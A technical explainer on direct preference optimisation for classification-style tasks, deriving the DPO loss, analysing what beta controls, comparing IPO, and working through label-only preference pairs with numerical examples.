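# Direct preference optimisation on classification-style reasoning tasks

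## Preference pairs, reference models and tasks with a fixed set of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a better one (the chosen response) and a worse one (the rejected response). Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and measures the change against a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* and tried it on summaries, dialogue and the sentiment of generated text. Those tasks are open-ended. For example, two summaries of the same article can both be good, and a reader may still prefer one.

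Researchers have since applied DPO to tasks where the answer comes from a short fixed list. For instance, Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026), in *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, used it to train a model to classify social media posts as polarising or not. In a task like this, the preferred response is the correct answer, which the dataset already contains. Supervised training can use that answer too, so it is not obvious what a rejected response adds.

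### How a language model assigns a probability to a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which may be one token or may split into "learn" and "-ing". At each position the model computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

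$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model has to choose between the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction, that each label is one token, and that their logits are 2, 1 and −1. Ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The log-odds of one label over another is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits because the softmax denominator cancels. Entailment has log-odds of 1 over neutral, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, converts log-odds back into a probability. Here $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, which would be the probability of entailment if neutral were the only alternative.

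For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the model multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens already written:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for the model, which this literature often calls a policy. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is what training code uses. Long responses have tiny probabilities even when the model is confident in every token. For example, sixty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 0.0018. When a paragraph of reasoning ends in a label, the label contributes only one or a few terms to a long sum.

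The model always gives some probability to tokens that are not labels. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) therefore divides the probability of a label by the total probability of all permitted labels, and uses the result as the model's confidence in its answer. The three probabilities in the example above are already normalised in this way.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts with given correct responses, using the cross-entropy loss $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) shows that cross-entropy, which in general compares two probability distributions, reduces to this negative log-probability when the target puts all its weight on one token. In the example, the loss is 0.35 if the correct label is entailment and 3.35 if it is contradiction.

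The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and their order matters. If $P$ is the three label probabilities above and $Q$ is the 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 given by an earlier copy of the model, the divergence is 0.094 with $P$ first and 0.106 with $Q$ first. Language model training uses both orders. Minimising cross-entropy amounts to minimising the divergence with the data distribution first and the model second, as Xie and colleagues point out. The penalty that keeps a model near its starting point puts the trained model first.

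### From human comparisons to a trained model

Before DPO, the standard way to train on preferences had three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used them to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first step was SFT on about 13,000 prompts with responses written by hired labellers. Labellers then ranked four to nine model responses to each prompt in a further set, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

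A ranking contains no scores, so the second step needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also serves to rate chess players and sports teams. If responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ have rewards $r(x, y_1)$ and $r(x, y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

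This is a softmax over two options, with rewards in place of logits. Rewards of 2 and 1 give a 73% probability that a labeller will prefer the first response, and so do rewards of 12 and 11, because only the difference matters. That difference is the log-odds of the preference. To fit the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues minimised $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over their comparisons, where $y_w$ is the chosen (winning) response and $y_l$ the rejected (losing) one. This loss is again cross-entropy, with the outcome of the comparison as the label.

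In the reinforcement learning step, the model maximises the reward minus a penalty that grows with its KL divergence from the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The frozen SFT model used to compute the penalty is called the reference model. DPO keeps the preference comparisons and the reference model but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Where no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a model on the chosen responses alone and use it as the reference model.

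Preference training developed around open-ended text. Ouyang and colleagues found that 45.6% of the prompts sent by OpenAI's customers asked for generation and 3.5% for classification. Their labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and a preference model that returns probabilities suits judgements with this much disagreement.

### One labelled example, two kinds of response

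Natural language inference is a classification task with three labels. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis. If the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected 570,152 such pairs. They showed online workers the caption of a photo and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the example sentences in their instructions were "There are animals outdoors" (true), one about puppies chasing a stick (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

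The running example, taken from this corpus, has the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". All five annotators chose entailment.

The language model's prompt contains the premise, the hypothesis and an instruction to choose one of the three labels. The response is either the label alone (a label-only answer) or some reasoning followed by the label (a reasoned answer). SFT needs only the correct response, while DPO needs a preference pair, which differs between the two forms. The reasoned answers here are invented for illustration.

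| Form of answer | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | entailment | neutral |
| Reasoned | The males are playing soccer, and soccer is a sport, so some men are playing a sport. Label: entailment | The males could be boys, so the premise does not settle whether any men are playing. Label: neutral |

In a label-only pair, each response contains only a label, and the two labels differ. If each label is a single token, the comparison takes place at one position, but words such as "contradiction" may take several tokens. In *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs*, Mahajan and Rangaswamy (2025) wrote their three classes as 0, 1 and 2 so that each label would be a single token.

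The two responses in the reasoned pair differ almost everywhere, but the gold label (the label that the dataset counts as correct) only shows which final word is right. The rejected reasoning in the table has some merit, since "males" does include boys. A chosen response can also reach the correct label through faulty reasoning. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to judge actions in a graphical interface from images taken before and after each action, sorts responses into chosen and rejected by the verdict alone and warns that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation.

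Gold labels are a kind of vote. Bowman and colleagues had four more annotators check each item in about a tenth of their corpus, and took as gold any label that at least three of the five people chose. All five agreed on 58.3% of the checked items, and 2% had no majority. A careful reader would therefore sometimes defend a label marked "wrong".

### Where the rejected response comes from

A labelled dataset supplies the chosen response, or at least its label, but no rejected response. Whoever builds the preference pairs has to create the rejected responses.

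Drawing the rejected label at random from the wrong labels takes the least compute, because it doesn't require running the model. With the logits used earlier, half of the draws for the soccer item would return contradiction, which is already 3 log-odds below entailment, and the other half would return neutral, which is only 1 below.

To make the comparison harder, Mahajan and Rangaswamy used the most probable wrong class as the rejected response. They obtained the probabilities of the three classes by running their SFT model on 790 posts it had not trained on. For the soccer item, the rejected label is always neutral. This method concentrates training on the classes the model confuses, but the gold labels are probably also least reliable in these cases. In the corpus of Bowman and colleagues, annotators agreed less on neutral than on either of the other two labels. Tasks with two labels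 offer no choice of rejected response, because only one label is incorrect. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) uses such pairs of correct and incorrect labels for paraphrase detection.

When answers include reasoning, the rejected ones usually come from the model itself, because datasets rarely include wrong reasoning. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 worked solutions to each school mathematics problem and split them by whether the final answer matched the gold answer. They then formed ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as chosen and a wrong one as rejected. If a problem had no correct sample, they used the human-written solution instead. They dropped problems with no wrong samples.

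Sampling therefore also selects the data, and it favours items that the model answers inconsistently. A model that answers an item correctly 95% of the time will get all five of five samples right in 77% of attempts, and the item then yields no pair. *Q-Reflector* draws five samples per input and keeps at most two rejected responses for each. Its 880 training inputs produced 559 pairs, so at least 321 inputs contributed nothing, some because their labels were disputed.

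Gupta and colleagues also sampled from their SFT model. To reduce false negatives (polarising posts that the model misses), they ranked correct answers first, then false positives (harmless posts that it flags as polarising), then false negatives. But each post is either polarising or not, so its wrong answers are all of one type, and every pair contrasts a correct answer with a wrong one. Any shift towards one type of error must therefore come from the number of pairs of each type in the dataset. In later runs, they gave the model two prompts per post, one encouraging each answer, which makes a wrong sample easier to obtain.

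### Measures of accuracy and confidence

Accuracy is the share of items the model labels correctly. It can overstate a model's ability when one class is common. In the test set that Gupta and colleagues used, 63.3% of posts are not polarising, so a model that labels every post as not polarising scores 63.3%.

Macro F1 corrects for this. For each class, precision ($P$) is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, recall ($R$) is the share of the class's true members that the model finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The model that never flags anything has an F1 of 0.775 on one class and zero on the other, which gives a macro F1 of 0.39.

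The other two measures concern confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_b) - \mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

Here $B_b$ is the set of predictions in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total number of predictions. Xie and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. A model that is 95% confident in every prediction and right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.15.

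AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly picked correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A value of 1 means every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, a model can score well even when its confidences are all far too high.

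## How the DPO loss is derived and what beta controls

DPO starts from the last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model is trained to maximise a reward and is penalised for moving away from a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used the exact solution to this problem to write the reward in terms of the model's probabilities. Beta sets the size of the penalty in the original problem but becomes a multiplier inside the DPO loss. Much of the disagreement about what beta does comes from this change of role.

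### The best policy for a given reward

For a prompt $x$ and a reward $r(x,y)$, the reinforcement learning step looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second term is a penalty equal to beta, a positive number, times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

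The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so the two terms combine into one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Because $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm. The denominator there becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its own sum, known as the partition function $Z(x)$, makes it one:

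$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The problem is now to minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The partition function $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the minimum is where the divergence is zero, which happens when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that multiplying the reward and beta by the same positive number leaves this policy unchanged, since only their ratio appears in it.

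Suppose the reference model gives one response a probability of 0.2 and all others together 0.8. Let the first response have a reward of 1 and the others 0. With beta at 1, the weight of the first response grows from 0.2 to $0.2e$, or 0.544, and the weights sum to 1.344, so the best policy gives the first response a probability of 0.405. With beta at 10 this probability is only 0.216, and with beta at 0.1 it is above 0.999. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which also covers DPO, states the usual conclusion from the formula, that a smaller beta lets the policy move farther from the reference model.

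### From the best policy to a loss

The formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels:

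$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho^*(y_w) - \beta \log \rho^*(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho^*(y) = \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The example above confirms this. With beta at 1, the best policy multiplies the probability of the first response by 2.023 and that of every other response by 0.744. The logarithms of these factors, 0.705 and −0.295, differ by 1, which is the reward gap given in the example.

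In practice, nobody knows the true reward or its best policy. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The log-ratio of a response $y$ compares the two models:

$$\ell(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Beta times the log-ratio is the response's implicit reward. The log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is the margin, $m$. The loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, and DPO minimises its average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs:

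$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big], \qquad m = \ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)$$

The DPO loss is the loss used to train an ordinary reward model, with implicit rewards in place of the reward model's scores. It requires four log-probabilities per preference pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model, and the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training.

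Suppose the chosen response has probability 0.2 under the reference model and the rejected response has probability 0.4, and that both have probability 0.3 under the trained model.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Trained probability | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Log-ratio | 0.405 | −0.288 |
| Implicit reward at beta 0.1 | 0.041 | −0.029 |
| Implicit reward at beta 1 | 0.405 | −0.288 |

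The margin is 0.693, or $\ln 2$, because the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have doubled. With beta at 0.1, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.069)$, about 52%, and the loss is 0.659. With beta at 1 the predicted probability is 67% and the loss is 0.405. Before training, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693 at any beta. (That this number equals the margin in the example is a coincidence. It comes from $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$.)

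The margin measures how far the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have moved from the reference model's odds. In the example, they rose from 1:2 to 1:1, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly even though the model gives both responses the same probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when the reference model favours the rejected response, DPO first has to overcome those odds. The margin does not depend on the overall level of the two probabilities, so trained probabilities of 0.03 and 0.03 would give the same margin and loss as 0.3 and 0.3.

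Rafailov and colleagues also proved that writing the reward in this form does not limit which preferences or best policies it can represent. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. Each family of such functions contains exactly one member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, provided that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability.

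The proof assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any response, independently for each prompt. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that such a network's implicit rewards cover only some reward functions. The exact equivalence with reinforcement learning therefore holds for an idealised model, and a trained language model can only approximate it.

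### The gradient and its weighting factor

The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference probabilities are constants. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, towards a higher probability for the chosen response and a lower probability for the rejected one. The bracket sets the direction of the step, and $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ scales its size.

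The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the probability that the implicit rewards currently assign to the wrong ranking. It starts at one half for every pair. With beta at 1, it is 0.95 for a pair with a margin of −3 and 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3, so training concentrates on the pairs that the implicit rewards still get wrong. (The appendix of Rafailov and colleagues prints this factor with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The version in their main text is correct.)

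Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with unlikelihood training, which also raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, but without this weighting. Log-probability has no lower limit, so making the rejected response less likely keeps reducing the unlikelihood loss, however improbable that response already is. On Reddit posts, a model trained this way produced summaries that were largely the word "when" repeated, so the researchers left the method out of their main comparisons on summaries and dialogue.

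### The first experiments with DPO

In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large continued the first few words of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six possible pairs from each set. Because they knew the true reward, they could plot it against the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that had access to the true reward, although both methods optimise the same objective.

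GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is). SFT on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve the model it started from. This last result matters most for classification, because a labelled dataset already permits SFT on the correct answers. In summarisation, the rejected responses carried information that the chosen ones lacked.

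Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. When the researchers gave the same two models news articles instead of Reddit posts, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

On dialogue data from Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations, DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's chosen responses. It did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

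Rafailov and colleagues set beta to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for the Reddit summaries, and they also tried 0.05, 1 and 5 in the sentiment runs. They say they barely tuned beta for the summaries. Their largest models had 6 billion parameters.

DPO always started from a model already trained with SFT. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for its customers, recommends the same order: SFT on some of the preferred responses, then DPO on the pairs. The reasoning is that a model that already favours correct responses needs smaller changes during DPO, so training is more stable and overfits less. The guide doesn't test this, since its worked example runs DPO alone. It also recommends DPO for subjective qualities such as tone and politeness, and advises against it for tasks without a clear human preference signal.

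### Why accounts of beta disagree

OpenAI lets customers set beta between 0 and 2, and its documentation describes higher values as more conservative and lower values as more aggressive. The 2025 guide suggests starting at around 1, although its example job uses 0.1. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and existing customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027.

Other works state the opposite. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a large beta makes the policy move aggressively and risks forgetting, while a small one keeps it close to the reference model. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which gives every pair its own beta, also links larger values with stronger updates. Notation also differs between papers. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the weight of the KL penalty as $1/\beta$, so a larger beta means a weaker penalty.

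The disagreement arises because beta has two separate effects. It determines how large a margin is needed for a low loss and how strongly each pair contributes to the gradient at a given margin.

Suppose that people prefer the chosen response with probability $p$ and that the dataset records many such judgements. The average loss is then lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = p$, which gives a margin of

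$$m = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a preference of 73%, the log-odds are about 1, so the margin that minimises the loss is about 1 when beta is 1 and about 10 when beta is 0.1. Reaching that margin multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 2.7 when beta is 1 and by about 22,000 when beta is 0.1. A high beta is conservative in the sense that a small change in the model is enough to account for the preferences.

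In the same formula, a higher beta makes a given margin stand for a more decisive preference, which is why some authors speak of a stronger preference signal. In the worked example, a margin of $\ln 2$ meant 52% at beta 0.1 and 67% at beta 1. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) expresses beta as the weight of the KL penalty divided by the amount of noise in the annotators' judgements. The preference data can't separate the two, because doubling both leaves the loss unchanged.

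The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ in front of the bracket scales the gradient. It equals $\beta/2$ at the start of training and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows.

| Margin | Odds multiplied by | Push at beta 0.1 | Push at beta 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| 0.69 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.038 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.027 | 0.00005 |

With beta at 1, the push starts ten times as large as with beta at 0.1. The two are equal at a margin of about 3.1, and at a margin of 10 the push is almost 600 times as large with beta at 0.1 as with beta at 1. With plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, the higher beta therefore moves the model farther in a short run but less far in a long one. The claim that a large beta strengthens updates is correct for the early steps. OpenAI's explanation for the conservative reading in its guide, that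 a larger beta makes the loss saturate at smaller differences in probability and so yields smaller updates, is correct for the later steps.

Beta also changes how much each pair influences training relative to the others. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) derives this effect for a related loss that has no reference model. In that loss, raising beta makes the training update shrink faster on pairs the model already ranks correctly and strengthens it on pairs the model ranks wrongly.

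Kruzhilov turned the two effects into a prediction. Suppose that training on a pair effectively stops once the push falls below some small tolerance $\tau$. Solving $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = \tau$ gives the margin at which this happens:

$$m_{\mathrm{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If beta is at or below $2\tau$, the loss gradient is too small from the start to move the model away from the reference model. Above $2\tau$, the final margin rises with beta, peaks near $4.6\tau$, and then falls.

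To test this, he trained a 4-billion-parameter model on human preference data with plain gradient descent, using five random seeds. The size of the first gradients was proportional to beta to within about 2%. The final KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token with beta at 0.002 and 0.54 with beta at 0.01, while at the smallest values of beta the model hardly changed. A fit to a wider range of beta values put $\tau$ at about 0.0006, which places the peak in divergence near a beta of 0.0028.

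Common values such as 0.1 lie far above that peak, in the range where raising beta keeps the model closer to the reference model. The peak can move, however. In Kruzhilov's account, $\tau$ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a learning rate a hundred times lower would move the peak to about 0.28. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.2 would then take the model farther from the reference model.

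### How Adam changes the picture

Language models are usually trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. A constant factor of beta in the gradient scales both quantities equally and cancels, so the first steps are about the same size whether beta is 0.1 or 1. The factor also cancels in RMSprop, the optimiser Rafailov and colleagues used, because it divides by the same kind of average.

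The cancellation fails only at tiny values of beta, because Adam adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Kruzhilov estimates that this constant makes no practical difference for beta between 0.01 and 0.2. In his AdamW runs with beta at one millionth or less, the constant did affect training, and the models stayed close to the reference model.

Adam also partly cancels the shrinking of the gradient. If the gradient shrinks on all pairs together, Adam scales the steps back up once its running averages have adjusted. But it can't remove differences between pairs in the same batch. A pair with a large margin still contributes less than a pair with a small one, and this difference is sharper at a high beta.

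So with Adam, a high beta no longer speeds up early training, but it still tends to limit further changes on pairs that are already well separated. The conservative reading therefore describes ordinary DPO runs better, and a sweep over beta by Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, also supports it. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on about 64,000 response pairs scored by GPT-4, then measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to its own, correcting for length.

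| Beta | Mistral-based model | Tulu 2 model |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

Lowering beta helped until the model had moved too far from the reference model. The best setting was 0.01 for one model and 0.02 for the other, well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for both. Halving beta from its best value took the Tulu 2 model below its score before DPO. Liu and colleagues also found that with a smaller beta, a larger share of tokens had large changes in probability. These results are for open-ended instructions, and the best beta for a classification task may differ.

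Losses are a poor basis for choosing beta. The loss depends only on the product of beta and the margin, so a low beta with a large margin can give the same loss as a high beta with a small one. Kruzhilov trained one model with beta at 0.01 and another with beta at 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one had moved about three times as far from the reference model as the other, and their win rates on an instruction benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points. Comparing values of beta requires a measure that doesn't contain beta, such as the margin itself, the KL divergence or task accuracy.

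### Preferences that are never in doubt

The optimal margin is the log-odds of the preference divided by beta. It rises from $1.4/\beta$ to $4.6/\beta$ as the preference probability $p$ rises from 0.8 to 0.99. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, considered the case where people always prefer the same response, so $p$ is 1. The log-odds are then infinite, which makes the optimal margin infinite for any value of beta. The optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability, and the KL penalty no longer affects where the optimum lies.

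When every preference is certain, the loss $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$ keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, so no finite margin minimises it. Beta controls how quickly the loss approaches zero.

Real preferences are seldom this certain, but small samples can make them look so. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent judges will all choose it about half the time. Most preference datasets record one judgement per pair, so the preference for each pair always looks unanimous.

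The older method, which trains a separate reward model, avoids the same problem even though that model also trains on preferences that look certain, and its ideal rewards are also infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that, in practice, regularisation during training keeps the reward model's scores finite, so the KL penalty works as intended when the language model maximises them. DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model.

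Azar and colleagues kept their experiments deliberately simple. In one, the policy chooses among three options without a prompt, and the dataset contains one comparison for each pair of options, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 steps with Adam, DPO had converged on the top option for every value of beta they tried. This confirms the mathematics, though a policy with three adjustable numbers can minimise its loss much further than a language model does in a few passes over its data. Azar and colleagues mention stopping early as a way to limit the problem.

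### A squared loss with a finite target

Azar and colleagues traced the problem to DPO implicitly maximising the log-odds of winning a comparison, which have no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds slightly more to its log-odds than raising it from 50% to 90%. They therefore proposed keeping the same KL penalty but maximising the probability of winning itself, which can't exceed 1. They called the method identity preference optimisation (IPO) because it leaves the probability untransformed.

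The derivation again starts from the closed-form optimum and ends in a loss on pairs. Up to a constant factor, and in the notation used here, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Each pair now has a finite target margin, which is 0.5 with beta at 1 and 5 with beta at 0.1. In the worked example, where the margin is 0.693, DPO would keep raising the margin, but IPO with beta at 1 would lower it towards 0.5, leaving the chosen response slightly less probable than the rejected one.

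Suppose there are two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and one is always preferred. The optimal IPO policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.51 at beta 10, 0.62 at beta 1 and 0.99 at beta 0.1. The optimal DPO policy gives it a probability of 1 at all three values, so IPO restores beta's control over the distance from the reference model.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls too little. IPO's finite target stops the margin from growing without limit, but it fixes only the ratio between the two responses relative to the reference model and leaves the rest of the distribution free. Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique only if the data cover every response to which the reference model gives nonzero probability, and their appendix constructs a case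 with infinitely many optima when the data don't. Language model datasets never cover every response, so the two probabilities of 0.3 in the worked example could both fall to 0.03 under IPO as well, with no change in the loss.

### Correct labels as certain preferences

Preference pairs built from correct and incorrect labels match the case that Azar and colleagues describe. The gold label is always the chosen response for a given item, so the recorded preference is certain.

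With gold labels, the best margin is infinite even when the annotators disagreed. Suppose four of five annotators chose entailment and one chose neutral. If the dataset kept the votes, the preference for entailment over neutral would be 80%, and the best margin would be $1.4/\beta$. The gold label discards the minority vote, so the preference becomes 100% and the best margin becomes infinite.

Conflicts between items can weaken this effect. When the model represents two items similarly but their gold labels differ, their preference pairs train it in opposite directions, and it behaves as if the preference were uncertain. Such conflicts are probably common in open-ended preference data, where annotators often disagree. A cleanly labelled dataset contains fewer of them, and a large model that memorises a small training set can distinguish even similar items.

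When labels only mark one answer as correct and the other as incorrect, beta can't determine where training would eventually end, but it still affects how far the model gets in the time available. Kruzhilov's stopping formula applies to pairs whose preference is certain. With his fitted tolerance of 0.0006, it gives a ceiling on the margin of about 7 at beta 1 and about 51 at beta 0.1. Those ceilings depend on the learning rate and the length of the run as much as on beta, so the three settings together limit how far the model moves from the reference model, as the KL penalty does in the derivation.

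## What theory predicts when the two responses are class labels

When the whole response is a label, the DPO loss is simple enough to solve by hand and compare with the cross-entropy loss of SFT. The formulas below are derived from the DPO loss, not from experiments. Like DPO's original derivation, they assume that the model can produce any probabilities, a limitation that *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out.

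### Two labels

Suppose a task has two labels, A and B. Let $q$ be the model's probability of A divided by its total probability of A and B, and let $q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the same quantity for the reference model. The odds of A over B are $q/(1-q)$, so for a pair with A chosen and B rejected, the margin is a difference between two log-odds:

$$m = \operatorname{logit}(q) - \operatorname{logit}(q_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(q) = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$$

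If the reference model gives both labels the same probability, its log-odds are zero. With beta at 1, the DPO loss is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\operatorname{logit}(q)\big) = -\log q$$

because the sigmoid undoes the logit. This is cross-entropy on the renormalised probability. Under these conditions DPO and SFT are the same training method. Any difference between them in a two-label task has to come from beta, from a reference model that leans towards one label, or from tokens that aren't labels.

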